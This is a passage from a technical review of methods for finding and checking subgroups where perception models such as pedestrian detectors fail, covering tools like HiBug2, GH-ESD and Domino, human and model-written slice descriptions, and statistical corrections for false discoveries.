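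Gannamaneni and colleagues then tested three methods that use no attribute table: Domino, Spotlight and SVM-FD, which trains a simple classifier to separate errors from correct results in CLIP's embedding space. They measured how far each method's top slice overlapped with the top five reference slices, dividing the number of images in both slices by the number in at least one:

| Method | Images in its top slice | Error rate | Overlap with the reference slices |
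|---|---|---|---|
| Domino | 11,726 | 62% | 0.13–0.24 |
| Spotlight | 4,050 | 92% | 0.31–0.32 |
| SVM-FD | 2,642 | 43% | 0.11–0.16 |

The researchers conclude that these slices are hard to act on. Domino's contained 64% of the model's errors, too many for one coherent cause, and its descriptions, such as "a band photo of a person", did not mention hats. But SVM-FD produced the description "a photo of a person wearing a hat", which covers one of the two conditions in the reference rules.

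The low overlaps make the three methods look worse than they are, because a small slice scores poorly even if it lies entirely inside a large one. The fifth reference slice, people with hats who are not bald, contains 9,795 images. Spotlight's slice contains 4,050 images, and its overlap of 0.31 with the reference slice means that about 3,300 of them, or four in five, show such people. Spotlight had therefore grouped people with hats without using any labels, although a person would still have had to recognise the hats in the images.

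The researchers also evaluated the methods differently. They checked whether the Systematic Weakness Detector's rules matched the reference rules, but for the other methods they compared the images. CLIP labelled 7,393 portraits as women with hats, while the annotations contain only 2,947. Even if CLIP had found all of them, the overlap would be 0.40. The reference list also contains only weaknesses that the chosen attributes can express, so a method would get no credit for finding a real weakness related to, say, the background.

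### Results on roads and railways

Gannamaneni and colleagues applied the method to three models that detect or outline people. The slices below are the largest and the worst of each model's top five:

| Data and model | Average error | Largest slice, corrected error | Worst slice, corrected error | Precision of the labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BDD100K, Faster R-CNN | 5.7% | Sharp picture, 12.6% | Sharp picture and occluded, 22.1% | Sharp 0.48, blurry 0.71 |
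| Cityscapes, SETR | 1.5% | Dark skin, 5.9% | Dark skin and adult, 10.5% | Dark skin 0.55, white skin 0.95 |
| RailSem19, Panoptic-FCN | 64.4% | Young, 86.6% | Young and dark skin, 100% | Young 0.42, adult 0.97; dark skin 0.56, white skin 0.89 |

All five slices on BDD100K include the condition "sharp picture", which is surprising because a detector should find people more easily in sharp pictures. Inaccurate labels are the likely explanation. When people checked the crops that CLIP had labelled sharp, they agreed with fewer than half of the labels. To correct for such errors, the method divides the observed difference in error rates by 0.48 + 0.71 − 1 = 0.19, which multiplies it by more than five. Working backwards from the published figures gives an observed difference of only about two percentage points between crops labelled sharp and blurry. Since the precisions in the correction come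 from small samples, the factor could plausibly be anywhere from under four to almost ten. The evidence for the 22% slice that seemed to account for more than half of this detector's errors is therefore much weaker than it appears. The slice's other condition, occlusion, is more credible because it came from the dataset's own annotations.

The Cityscapes result is more reliable, because the correction only doubled the observed difference. The published figures imply that, even before the correction, the model failed on about 3.6% of the people labelled dark-skinned, more than twice the average. It is less clear what the label measures, since almost half of these people did not have dark skin according to the human check. Some may have been standing in shadow, which could lead CLIP to label their skin as dark and also make them harder for the model to outline. To tell whether skin colour or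 lighting explains the failures, testers would have to label both by hand. If the weakness does concern dark skin, the manufacturer has to improve the model, because the vehicle's ODD cannot exclude dark-skinned pedestrians.

On RailSem19, a set of images taken from trains and trams, CLIP labelled 45% of the adults as young. The perception model's observed error rate on young people was roughly 70%, only slightly above its very high average error rate, while the corrected rate was 86.6%.

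The program presumably capped the corrected error rate for young people with dark skin at 100%. The researchers also report that this slice's error rate is 46 percentage points above the average of 64.4%, which would make it an impossible 110%. The 100% figure therefore may not mean that the model missed everyone in the slice.

A value above 100% shows that at least one input to the formula was wrong for this slice. The method multiplied the precisions of "young" (0.42) and "dark skin" (0.56) to get about 0.24. If correct, this means that fewer than one in four people with both labels had both properties. The calculation assumes that CLIP's mistakes on age and skin colour are unrelated, but a dark or blurred crop could cause both. The slice contains an estimated 173 people, few enough to label the relevant crops by hand and calculate the error rate directly.

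The correction is most useful for identifying which slices to check. It changes little when the labels are good, and its results are too uncertain to report as error rates when the labels are poor.

### HiBug2 lets a language model choose the attributes

*HiBug2* (Chen, Zhao and Xu, 2025) uses a GPT model to propose properties of the main object, the background and the whole image, rather than fixing a list in advance. The model receives pairs of images from the dataset and names the differences between them. It also answers questions about what could make the task difficult, for example by causing badly placed boxes.

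The model then lists the permitted values, called tags, for each property and extends the list based on some of the images. A fixed list prevents overlapping values such as "young", "teens" and "12", which an earlier version produced for age. The model then assigns each image one tag per property, with "not visible" as an option. Tagging 10,000 images takes about half an hour with 50 requests running at the same time.

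The search works like rule searches on ordinary tables and requires each rule to match at least ten samples. It then removes a rule if the model performs better on the samples matching it than on those matching a shorter version of the same rule.

Chen and colleagues tested four detectors of cars and pedestrians on 2,481 KITTI images, using rules with three tags. They counted a rule as an error slice if its average IoU was at least 0.2 below the detector's overall average. This gave between 2,014 and 4,808 error slices per detector. Each slice had at least ten samples, so thousands of slices from so few images must overlap heavily.

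Chen and colleagues checked whether such slices are separate faults. They trained an image classifier further on 20 pictures of white, sitting teddy bears, a group it had classified correctly only half the time. Its accuracy rose to 87.5% on this group and from 84.0% to 86.2% on slices that shared one of the two tags, but fell from 82.9% to 79.1% on the remaining slices. They conclude that error slices with different tags are not necessarily distinct faults. The number of slices is therefore a poor measure of how many problems a detector has.

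The four detectors agreed on an average of 86% of the worst tenth of slices, compared with 31% for three image classifiers. Chen and colleagues take this to mean that detectors fail mainly where the task itself is hard. If so, replacing one detector with another would not remove the weaknesses. But the slices share many images, so a few very difficult images could put the same hundreds of slices in the worst tenth for all four detectors.

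The slices helped with choosing training data. Training on 500 additional images from the worst slices raised one detector's average precision from 65.1% to 68.3%, while training on 500 random images raised it only to 65.5%.

### How much wrong tags matter

Chen and colleagues do not correct for wrong tags, arguing that a few mislabelled samples hardly change a slice's average. This is reasonable for a large slice with a common property, but wrong tags affect rare properties more. Suppose 20 of 1,000 pedestrians use a wheelchair, and a model tags both users and non-users correctly 95% of the time. It tags 19 of the 20 users correctly, but also tags 49 of the other 980 pedestrians as wheelchair users. Only 28% of the tagged pedestrians then use a wheelchair, so the slice's average could hide a serious weakness.

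*Operating Within the Operational Design Domain* (Ünal, Dierend and colleagues, 2026) tested more recent models on a wider range of driving conditions. It used ten images for each of 232 ODD elements, including road markings, signs, road surfaces and weather. Given a simple list of all the elements, GPT-4o named the right one for 40% of the images. Dividing the list among five prompts, each written for a specialist in one area and containing step-by-step instructions, raised this to 73%. With the same prompts, Gemini 2.5 Pro also reached 73%, Llama 4 Maverick 67% and Molmo-72B 45%.

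All four models are more than a year old, and current ones may do better. The correction depends most on how often the models name elements that are absent, but the test could not measure this because each image had only one annotated element. Ünal and colleagues measured it on a second dataset with fewer, more common elements. Gemini 2.5 Pro found 98% of the elements, but only 71% of its answers were right. GPT-4o found 92%, and 82% of its answers were right. The researchers consider the models good enough for offline analysis, where people can correct them, but not for checking the ODD on board a vehicle.

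### GH-ESD scores written hypotheses

Tags cannot easily describe relationships. The tags "bicycle", "person" and "occluded" apply equally to a bicycle hidden by a person and to a person hidden by a bicycle. Zhang and colleagues' method, GH-ESD, therefore uses phrases, which come from two sources.

A large language model receives a short description of the task, such as detecting bicycles, and lists situations in which a detector might fail. It receives no images, so these hypotheses reflect general knowledge about what is difficult. Separately, a vision-language model describes marked regions in a sample of the images. The language model collects recurring details from these descriptions, such as "occlusion: by car", and turns them into phrases.

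A vision-language model then compares every phrase with every evaluation unit. It receives the image, the coordinates of the box and an instruction to answer "yes" if the region matches the phrase and "no" otherwise. Before a model of this kind produces a word, it calculates a number for each possible word, with higher numbers for likelier words. GH-ESD reads the numbers for "yes" and "no" and converts them into a score between 0 and 1:

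score = e^yes / (e^yes + e^no)

If the numbers are 2.0 and 0.5, the score is about 0.82. Zhang and colleagues also tried asking the model to state a score directly or to choose between "yes", "no" and "not sure". On part of their benchmark, average precision fell from 0.47 to 0.23 and 0.18, respectively.

### The steepest of many windows

A high score only means that a region fits the phrase. To decide whether the phrase describes a weakness, GH-ESD checks whether errors become more frequent as the score rises:

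1. It keeps the units with a score above 0.5.
2. It sorts them by score and moves a window along the sorted list.
3. In each window with enough units, for example at least five, it fits a straight line to the errors as a function of the score.
4. It takes the steepest upward slope from all the windows and accepts the hypothesis if this slope is greater than 0.2.

A slope of 0.2 means that the error rate rises by two percentage points for each 0.1 increase in the score. Zhang and colleagues prefer using the slope to setting a fixed limit on the error rate because normal error rates vary between situations. They also expect wrong matches to produce no steady upward trend.

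Taking the steepest window undermines that expectation. Suppose a phrase has nothing to do with the errors, and the detector misses 10% of the matching pedestrians at random. In windows of five people with evenly spaced scores, about one window in six slopes upwards by chance, and every such slope is greater than 0.2. With 200 people in 40 separate windows, the probability that at least one window passes is over 99%. Larger windows reduce the problem, but phrases with more matches still get more chances to pass. A single steep window also doesn't show that the error rate rises consistently, since the rate could fall in all the others.

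The test can also reject a real weakness. If a detector misses 40% of the people behind parked vans, and this rate is the same at a score of 0.6 as at 0.9, there is no upward trend. Comparing them with people who are not behind vans would reveal the weakness, but the first step has removed most of that second group. In one example from Zhang and colleagues, GH-ESD rejected "very distant cars" because the trend was inconsistent. Distance is one of the best-known causes of missed objects, so the test may have rejected a real weakness here.

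Zhang and colleagues offer a second version that does not fit straight lines but uses Spearman's rank correlation, which measures how consistently one quantity rises with another, at several window sizes. A hypothesis passes only if the correlation is at least 0.5 and unlikely to arise by chance (p < 0.05). On their benchmark, this version did about as well as the original, with F1 scores (which combine precision and recall) of 0.78 and 0.77 respectively. The result remained stable when they applied the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false discoveries when many hypotheses are tested.

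Rank correlation is the better choice because it requires evidence that the trend is more than chance. But the near-equal scores do not show that the steepest slope is safe to use on ordinary data, because the benchmark contains hardly any of the random errors that would make it unreliable.

### The GESD benchmark and its results

Zhang and colleagues built this benchmark, GESD, from about 12,000 everyday photographs, KITTI street scenes and pictures of faces. They collected the errors of four detectors and one model that outlines objects. Three experienced researchers reviewed the errors and defined 21 slices for detection and 21 for outlining, such as "closed umbrella missed" or "dumpster mistaken for a truck". Annotators then spent 1,500 hours assigning errors to the slices and correcting the boxes and outlines.

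Finally, the team replaced the models' results with the correct answers for every object outside the slices. This makes scoring easier because every remaining error belongs to a known slice. But a real detector also makes many errors that fit no pattern, and a search has to handle them.

On the detection slices, GH-ESD performed better than HiBug2, which Zhang and colleagues reproduced with newer language models than the original had used:

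| Measure | GH-ESD | HiBug2 with GPT-5.2 | HiBug2 with Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision@5 | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| Precision@10 | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Precision@20 | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.52 |

GH-ESD's advantage is small for the first five samples and larger further down the list. This suggests that both methods find clear examples, but that GH-ESD's scores rank the less obvious ones better.

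GH-ESD returned 102 hypotheses, of which 74% matched a true slice, and together they covered 90% of the true slices. HiBug2 returned 3,666 tag combinations, of which 36% matched a true slice, and together they covered 71%. An engineer can read 102 phrases in a few minutes, but 3,666 combinations need further sorting. The percentages are less certain than the counts because Gemini 2.5 Pro judged which slices matched and had also written GH-ESD's hypotheses.

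A phrase can also be wrong even when its Precision@10 is high. One true slice consisted of people in cars whom the detectors had missed. GH-ESD's best match had a Precision@10 of 0.9, so nine of its top ten samples were people in cars, but its phrase was "out of focus person". An engineer who relied on that phrase would collect blurred pictures of pedestrians.

Some phrases are also of limited use even when they are accurate. "Dumpsters or large bins that look like a truck" reached a precision of 1.0, but "look like a truck" nearly restates the detector's mistake without identifying whether colour, shape or viewing angle causes the confusion.

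Zhang and colleagues used another slice, bicycles partly hidden by a person, to improve a detector. Its average precision on bicycles rose from 27.2% to 28.6% after further training on all bicycle images. It reached 33.6% with training that tracked which images probably showed such bicycles and gave more weight to groups with high losses. The slice may not account for the whole gain, because the weighted training also used a learning rate five times as high.

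### Readable slices and unlisted causes

A slice found through attributes or phrases comes with a name, which is an advantage over a cluster of pictures. But generated lists, like fixed ones, may be incomplete, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge about their hypotheses.

A language model makes the list longer, but mostly with difficulties that are already well known. In GH-ESD, hypotheses from general knowledge alone reached a Precision@10 of 0.62, while those from the images alone reached 0.21. Together they reached 0.73, so the images did contribute something. However, the benchmark contains only slices that three experts could recognise and name, so it does not test how well the method finds an overlooked cause like the chest drain in the X-rays.

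Testers can partly fill this gap by searching embeddings. They can remove the misses that belong to a named slice, look for clusters among the remaining pedestrians, and add a column whenever a cluster suggests a new attribute.

The testers of the invented detector would naturally add a column for clothing, since their cluster contained many people in dark clothes on wet roads at night. However, CLIP labelled clothing unreliably on BDD100K, which has many night scenes. Of the people it labelled as wearing dark clothing, 76% were, but it recognised only 30% of those in bright clothing. Almost everyone can appear to be wearing dark colours in a dark image, where a detector is also more likely to miss people. The testers should therefore check the clothing labels separately for day and night, because a single precision figure for the whole dataset would hide the labelling errors that coincide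 with the detector's errors.

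## Describing a slice and checking the description

Someone has to describe each cluster in words, because engineers cannot use a label like "cluster 7" to collect more images or to program a vehicle to avoid those conditions. A wrong description can turn a good search result into a false claim about the detector.

### The returned samples and the described group

The returned samples, the description and the described group are easy to confuse. The returned samples are the pedestrians an algorithm puts into a slice. The description is the phrase a person or a model writes about them. The described group is every pedestrian who fits that phrase, including those the algorithm didn't put in the slice.

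A claim such as "the detector often misses people pushing bicycles" is about everyone who fits the description. A slice's miss rate is measured only on the samples the algorithm returned, and it can differ greatly from the rate for the whole group. Suppose 300 people in a test set are pushing bicycles and the detector misses 30 of them, a rate of 10%, which is also its average. An algorithm returns a slice of 30 of these people, with 24 misses and six hits. The description fits everyone in the slice, and the slice's miss rate is 80%, even though the detector misses people pushing bicycles no more often than average.

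### Whether people describe slices correctly

In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues tested how often this kind of mistake happens. They trained an image classifier to recognise objects in COCO photographs and picked five kinds of object: aeroplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli. For each kind, Domino and PlaneSpot each returned four slices, and the researchers made four more as a baseline by drawing at random from the images in which the classifier had missed the object. This gave 60 slices.

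Fifteen computer science students with some background in machine learning or computer vision each saw 12 slices, without knowing which method had produced them. Each slice appeared as 20 images, with the classifier's errors outlined in red. For each slice, the student described one group on which the classifier seemed to do poorly and selected the images that belonged to it. Three students looked at each slice, and the researchers treated the resulting 180 descriptions as hypotheses about the classifier.

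To check a hypothesis, they used CLIP to find the images that best matched its wording and labelled up to 40 that really fitted. The hypothesis counted as correct if the classifier's accuracy on these images was more than 20 percentage points lower than on typical images of the same object. For 44 hypotheses they could not find even 15 fitting images, so they could test only 136:

| Source of the slice | Images that fitted the description, out of 20 | Correct hypotheses |
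|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 8.8 | 35% |
| PlaneSpot | 12.8 | 49% |
| Domino | 12.9 | 73% |

The slice discovery methods therefore helped, although only the difference between Domino and the random errors was statistically significant. Even with Domino, about one hypothesis in four was wrong.

Students found fitting descriptions for PlaneSpot's slices as easily as for Domino's, but the descriptions for PlaneSpot's slices were correct less often. Coherence also did not predict correctness among individual hypotheses. The rank correlation between the number of fitting images and the size of the accuracy gap was 0.08, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Hypotheses that fitted at least 15 of the 20 images were correct 60% of the time, compared with 61% for all hypotheses from the two algorithms. The sample is too small to rule out a weak relationship, but a strong one would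 have shown up.

Johnson and colleagues were not surprised, because the algorithms search for groups with many errors and can form one by selecting the failures from an ordinary group, as in the bicycle example.

The students also disagreed with each other. All three gave equivalent descriptions for only 25% of the algorithms' slices, such as one that they all described as broccoli on pizza. For 30% of the slices, all three descriptions were different. These figures probably understate the disagreement, because the researchers counted two descriptions as equivalent if either of two annotators thought so. At least one annotator marked 48 pairs as equivalent, but both agreed on only 26 of them.

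The individual verdicts are rough because, with 15 images that fit a hypothesis, three can change the accuracy by 20 points. The images for the check also appear to come from the same pool that the algorithms searched, so errors from a slice could count as evidence for the hypothesis drawn from it.

It is also unclear how well the results carry over to driving. The classifier did not predict bounding boxes, the images were everyday photographs, and both algorithms date from 2022. Driving engineers might do better than students because they know their data, but a blurred pedestrian at night is harder to describe than a giraffe in an everyday photograph.

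Newer user studies do not settle this. The six driving engineers who tried VISLIX worked with everyday photographs, and Yan and colleagues recorded their opinions but did not check whether their conclusions were correct. Chen and colleagues had four practitioners compare HiBug2 with its predecessor on a classifier of bear species. All four preferred HiBug2 on every criterion, including how useful the slices seemed, but this does not show that the slices led them to the right conclusions.

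### Descriptions written by models

A model can describe a slice in place of a person. Domino compares the average embedding of the slice with the embeddings of many ready-made phrases and picks the closest phrase, even if none of them fits. *PRIME* (2023) lists some of Domino's descriptions for animal photographs, including "a photo of the titanic sinking" for a group of foxes.

Gao, Ilharco and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models*, checked such descriptions on new images. They ran Domino on two image classifiers, ViT-H/14 and the weaker ResNet-50, and used two language tools, BERT and OFA, to describe the slices. Of BERT's descriptions, 61.6% were nonsensical or did not mention the object being classified, compared with 33.3% of OFA's. For each remaining description, the researchers took the first 50 matching images from a large web collection and counted how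 often the classifier failed.

They compared these descriptions with ones that people had developed in their own tool, AdaVision. A user types in a description, looks at matching images from the web and marks the failures. The tool then searches for similar images, and the user can reword the description as the pattern becomes clearer. The test left out images that users had already seen:

| Description used to find new images | Failure rate, ViT-H/14 | Failure rate, ResNet-50 |
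|---|---|---|
| Only the object's name | 1.3% | 15.7% |
| Domino with BERT | 8.6% | 20.4% |
| Domino with OFA | 7.3% | 25.5% |
| Developed by people in AdaVision | 28.5% | 56.9% |

Gao and colleagues describe Domino's failure rates as close to the baselines. For ViT-H/14, Domino's rate is close to the 11.5% failure rate on the original validation images, but that baseline uses a looser definition of failure. Domino's sensible descriptions did lead to harder new images than the object's name alone, but the difference was much smaller than with AdaVision's descriptions. AdaVision's lead reflects more than human judgement, because its users could search billions of images while Domino had only the validation set.

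A description can be accurate but leave out whatever caused the errors, which makes it harder to reject than a nonsensical one. For example, "a woman sitting on a chair holding a broom" was accurate, but ViT-H/14 failed on only 10% of new images that fitted it.

These language tools are now old, and current models rarely produce such nonsense, but their descriptions can still be vague. Alblas and colleagues gave GPT-5 mini a collage of ten images from each cluster and asked for the five most important features the images shared. For the military vehicles on which the classifier was only 44% accurate, the answer was "silhouette, color, angle, background, lighting". This answer names properties without giving their values and omits the obvious common feature, the poor quality of the video.

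The results were better for the dog photographs. The researchers checked the leading words for eight of the nine clusters, and the words fitted between 79% and 100% of the images. But a word can fit a cluster without distinguishing it from the rest, and checking the word only on that cluster's images cannot reveal this. The description of the weakest cluster began with "centered subject", which fitted 93% of its images, but four of the other eight clusters also had "centered" in their descriptions, and the classifier did much better on them.

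VISLIX uses a longer procedure. A vision-language model answers a fixed set of questions about each error, such as what the weather is like and whether something blocks the view. A language model asks up to ten further questions and writes an explanation of that error. VISLIX then removes the explanations that differ most from the others, and the language model summarises the rest to describe the whole slice. This filter removes some mistaken explanations, but it can also hide that a slice contains two different problems.

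In one slice from the dog detector, the summary attributed the errors to the model mistaking towels, pillows or furniture for parts of a dog. Yan and colleagues think it more likely that these objects hid part of the dog or that the detector found only part of it. Most of the separate explanations were sound and mentioned both the partial detection and the furniture, but the language model linked the two incorrectly when it combined the explanations. An engineer who relied on the summary would collect pictures of empty sofas instead of partly hidden dogs. VISLIX also misinterpreted very small detections, and giving the model their size did not reliably help.

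Konforti and colleagues raise a more basic problem: a separate language model has no information about how the model under test reached its answer. CB-SLICE avoids this by changing each of the classifier's own concept predictions in turn and measuring how much the change affects which slice an image belongs to. The concepts with the largest effect become the description. However, an ordinary pedestrian detector does not predict such concepts.

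Asking several people or models to describe a slice is useful mainly for collecting alternative descriptions. Johnson and colleagues suggest that a team could discuss several candidates for the same slice. Agreement is less useful as evidence that a description is correct, because everyone sees the same selected images and can draw the same wrong conclusion. Three people shown the 30 bicycle pictures would probably all write "pushing a bicycle".

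### Checking a description

The remedy is to test the words on people who did not lead to them. The check has five steps:

1. The testers write the description and a short guide to borderline cases.
2. They gather new samples that might fit, whether or not the detector found the people in them.
3. Labellers decide which samples fit, without seeing the detector's results.
4. The testers calculate the miss rate for everyone who fits.
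5. They look for counterexamples.

A usable description lets someone else decide whether a new image fits. Johnson and colleagues told participants to avoid phrases such as "small tennis rackets", because "small" has no clear cutoff. They also asked for a single concept, after people in a pilot study had written descriptions such as "silhouetted giraffe OR giraffe with striped animal". Joining groups with "or" can make a description fit almost any slice.

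The guide specifies what the description leaves ambiguous. For "people feeding a giraffe", the researchers required at least one person in the picture and food in either the person's hand or the giraffe's mouth. People just standing near a giraffe did not count. The researchers took care to keep these rules consistent with the images the participant had selected, so that they would be testing the description as the participant meant it.

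The labellers must not see the detector's results, because their decisions on borderline cases could then distort the miss rate. Suppose 400 pedestrians clearly fit a description and the detector misses 80 of them, or 20%. Another 100 wear medium-grey coats that might or might not count as dark, and the detector misses 20 of them, also 20%. A labeller who knows the results might accept the 20 misses and reject the 80 hits. The miss rate would rise to 100/420, or about 24%, even though each decision seems defensible. The labellers should therefore see the pictures without predicted boxes or red outlines.

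The samples must also include successes. The text search in VISLIX does not meet this condition because it compares the user's query with written explanations, which only errors have. The engineer's search for cars in snow could therefore find only errors. The program added similar-looking correct detections to these, but it did not look for every correctly detected car in snow. GH-ESD does better because it compares each written hypothesis with both correct detections and misses.

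Counterexamples can show how to correct a description. Some are people who fit the description but whom the detector easily finds. If most of them stood under street lamps, the difficulty may be unlit roads. Others are people who lack one of the listed properties but whom the detector misses just as often. If it also misses one in five people in light clothing on wet roads at night, clothing does not belong in the description. Johnson and colleagues recommend that tools show users counterexamples, because most tools retrieve the images most similar to those that suggested the hypothesis, and this can reinforce a mistaken belief.

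### How the choice of samples changes the result

Finding every image that fits a description can take a lot of work, so researchers often rank the images with CLIP and label only the best matches. These tend to be clear, typical examples. In Johnson and colleagues' study, the classifier recognised broccoli in 88% of the 100 images that best matched "a photo of broccoli", but in only 58% of all broccoli images. Researchers could therefore miss a group on which the model performs poorly, because the search returned the group's easiest images. To compensate, Johnson and colleagues compared each group with images they had found by a similar search.

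They also repeated the evaluation in two other ways. In one, they compared the same fitting images with all images of the object. In the other, they changed the search as well. A plain search for giraffes with zebras may return pictures that look very much like giraffes but contain no zebra. The changed search instead ranked images by how much better they matched "giraffe with zebras" than "giraffe". The share of correct hypotheses varied widely:

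| Search for fitting images | Compared with | Random errors | PlaneSpot | Domino | All hypotheses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | Typical images of the object | 35% | 49% | 73% | 51% |
| Plain | All images of the object | 20% | 41% | 53% | 37% |
| Contrasting | All images of the object | 48% | 67% | 89% | 68% |

The order of the methods stayed the same, so the conclusion that Domino helped is fairly secure, but the percentages are much less certain. In a small trial with five descriptions, 75% of the images from the contrasting search matched their description, compared with 48% from the plain search. But the classifier was right on only 30% of the matching images from the contrasting search, compared with 47% from the plain search. Both searches used the same descriptions and classifier, so the difference in accuracy came from which matching images each search returned.

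Labelling every sample avoids the problem. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (Yang, Hong and colleagues, 2024) describes SemSlicer, a tool that does this for text. Suppose a classifier for abusive comments wrongly flags a few harmless ones about Muslims, and a developer wants to know whether it does so regularly. A keyword search for "muslim" or "islam" misses relevant comments that mention only Saudi Arabia or Turkey. SemSlicer instead has a language model answer a yes-or-no question about every comment. Yang and colleagues argue that moderately accurate answers can be enough to detect a weak group. For a slice such as pedestrians at night, relying on these answers is risky if the labelling model has trouble with the same dark pictures as the detector, so people should check them.

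### From 40% to 20% in the invented example

The testers of the invented detector describe their cluster as "dark clothing, wet road, night". Their guide defines dark clothing as a black, dark blue or dark grey jacket and trousers, a wet road as one that shows reflections or standing water, and night as the time when the sun is below the horizon.

They then turn to the confirmation half. The position and clock identify every recording made at night, so labellers need to look only at pedestrians in those recordings. They judge the road and the clothing from the pictures, without seeing the detector's results, and find 400 people who fit all three conditions. Only then do the testers look up how many of them the detector missed:

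| Group | Pedestrians | Misses | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cluster in the discovery half | 300 | 120 | 40% |
| Everyone who fits the description in the confirmation half | 400 | 80 | 20% |
| Everyone else in the confirmation half | 9,600 | 920 | 9.6% |

The correct miss rate for the description is 20%. The detector misses people in dark clothing on wet roads at night about twice as often as other people. The cluster's miss rate was four times the detector's average, so if the testers had used it for the description, they would have overstated the problem by a factor of two.

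The miss rate may have fallen partly because the testers picked the cluster for its high rate, some of which may have been luck. The description may also cover many people who are easier to detect than those in the cluster, for example because the cluster's pictures share another difficulty that the description leaves out. To tell these explanations apart, the testers can have the labellers apply the same guide to the discovery half. If the miss rate of everyone who fits the description is close to 20% there too, the wording explains most of the fall. If it is close to 40%, the description matches the cluster well, and the fall must come from chance or from differences between the drives.

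If the wording turns out to be the cause, the testers can compare the missed and detected people in the discovery half and look for a condition the description left out, such as a lack of street lighting. The reworded description is best tested on new drives, because the testers have already used the confirmation half.

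## Testing whether a slice is real and stable

In the confirmation half, the hypothetical detector missed 20% of the people in dark clothing on wet roads at night and 9.6% of everyone else. Before acting on this, the testers need to check whether the difference is more than chance and, separately, whether the slice returns when someone repeats the search or changes the model. A slice that returns every time may still be due to chance if every search used the same recordings. A real weakness can also return with different members, because an algorithm may set the slice's boundaries differently each time.

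### How searching produces false discoveries

Hämäläinen and Webb (2017), in *A Tutorial on Statistically Sound Pattern Discovery*, call a pattern a false discovery if it appears in the sample but does not hold in the population. If no real pattern exists, a single test at the usual 5% significance level has a 5% chance of producing a false discovery. Chung and colleagues calculate that eight independent tests have a 34% chance of producing at least one. With 200 independent tests, the chance is over 99.9%, and we would expect about ten false discoveries.

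Searching for the worst slices also exaggerates their error rates. Suppose a detector has a true miss rate of 10% on each of 200 separate groups of 100 pedestrians. In the group with the most misses, it will typically miss about 19 people. A tester who saw only that group's results would think the detector missed pedestrians there almost twice as often as elsewhere.

A score that rewards large slices can still rank a random slice above a real one. *Optimal Subgroup Discovery at Every Support Threshold* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) simulated a common score that multiplies a group's share of the data by its deviation from the whole. One group covered 8% of the data and truly deviated, while another covered 15% and was a random sample. With 30 samples from the first group and proportionally more from the second, the score ranked the random group higher in over 20% of trials, because multiplying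 an unreliable estimate by the group's size also multiplies its noise.

Some tools test each candidate slice before reporting it. *FreaAI* (Ackerman, Raz and Zalmanovici, 2021) uses the hypergeometric test, which gives the probability that a random draw of the same number of records would contain at least as many errors. A candidate must also contain at least two errors, or 0.5% of all errors if that is more. The hypergeometric test suits a slice named in advance, but when a search finds the slice, the strength of the evidence also depends on how many other candidates could have passed.

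### Confirmation on data the search has not used

The simplest protection against chance findings is to write down the slice and then test it on new data. Only the slices tested on the new data count toward the number of tests, however many the search examined. If the search covers 9.8 million rules and only one is tested on new data, no correction is needed. Testing all 9.8 million on the discovery data with the Bonferroni correction would require a p-value below about 0.000000005 for each rule. The p-value is the probability of a result at least this bad if the slice were no worse than the rest.

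Setting aside confirmation data leaves less data for the search, so testers may miss small slices. Testers who check several slices on the confirmation data still need to correct for the number of slices they check, and there are four common ways to do this.

The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted error probability by the number of tests. For 200 slices and an overall limit of 5%, each p-value must be at most 0.05/200 = 0.00025. This keeps the probability of any false discovery below 5%, but it discards many real slices when the number of tests is large.

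The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure instead limits the expected share of false discoveries among the accepted slices. Testers sort the m p-values from smallest to largest and find the last rank k whose p-value is at most 0.05 × k/m. They accept the slices up to and including that rank. The guarantee holds if the tests are independent or related in certain ways. Tests on overlapping slices are often not independent, though. For example, "night" and "night AND wet road" contain many of the same people.

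The Benjamini–Yekutieli procedure works with any kind of dependence. It divides each Benjamini–Hochberg limit by 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/m, which is about 5.9 for 200 tests. The table shows the five smallest p-values from an invented set of 200:

| Rank | p-value | Bonferroni limit | Benjamini–Hochberg limit | Benjamini–Yekutieli limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00002 | 0.00025 | 0.00025 | 0.00004 |
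| 2 | 0.00006 | 0.00025 | 0.00050 | 0.00009 |
| 3 | 0.00040 | 0.00025 | 0.00075 | 0.00013 |
| 4 | 0.00090 | 0.00025 | 0.00100 | 0.00017 |
| 5 | 0.00400 | 0.00025 | 0.00125 | 0.00021 |

If none of the other 195 meets its limit, Benjamini–Hochberg accepts four slices and the other two procedures accept two. A team that only wants to decide where to collect more images can tolerate a few false discoveries, so it can use Benjamini–Hochberg. A slice that fails the test may still be a real weakness, so the team cannot treat it as safe.

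These three procedures require the number of tests in advance. Slice Finder, the rule search by Chung and colleagues, lets users keep asking for more slices, so it uses alpha-investing, which starts with a small allowance for error. Each test uses up some or all of the allowance, and each slice that passes restores some. Slice Finder risks the whole allowance on every test, on the assumption that the large slices at the front of its queue are the real ones. One failed test can therefore leave little or nothing for the slices further back, including small but serious ones.

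Chung and colleagues compared alpha-investing with Bonferroni and Benjamini–Hochberg on their census data and report that alpha-investing identified problematic slices slightly more accurately. This is weak evidence because they do not explain how they knew which slices in real census data were false, and their account of Bonferroni is contradictory. They call it conservative, which should mean few false discoveries, but also say it has a high false-discovery rate. A better argument for alpha-investing is that users can keep searching without fixing the number of tests in advance. A team with a finished list of slices and a separate confirmation set does not need that flexibility.

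### SubROC's randomisation test

Siegl, Coşkun and colleagues (2025), in *SubROC*, combine a separate test set with a correction. Their tool searches tables for groups in which a two-class classifier ranks cases poorly. One of its measures is ROC AUC, the probability that a random positive case gets a higher score than a random negative one. The procedure has five steps:

1. Divide the data at random into four equal parts, for training, searching, testing significance and evaluating the results.
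2. Search the second part for weak groups.
3. For each group found, draw 1,000 random subsets of the third part with the same size and the same balance of classes.
4. Take as the p-value the share of these subsets on which the classifier does at least as badly as on the group.
5. Apply the Benjamini–Yekutieli procedure at 5%.

With the third step, the test doesn't need a formula for how ROC AUC varies in small groups, because the random subsets show this directly.

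Siegl and colleagues compared a basic search, which ranks groups only by how poorly the classifier does, with the full method. The full method also rewards size and balanced classes, and lowers the score of a group that is hardly worse than a broader version of itself. These are the results for ROC AUC:

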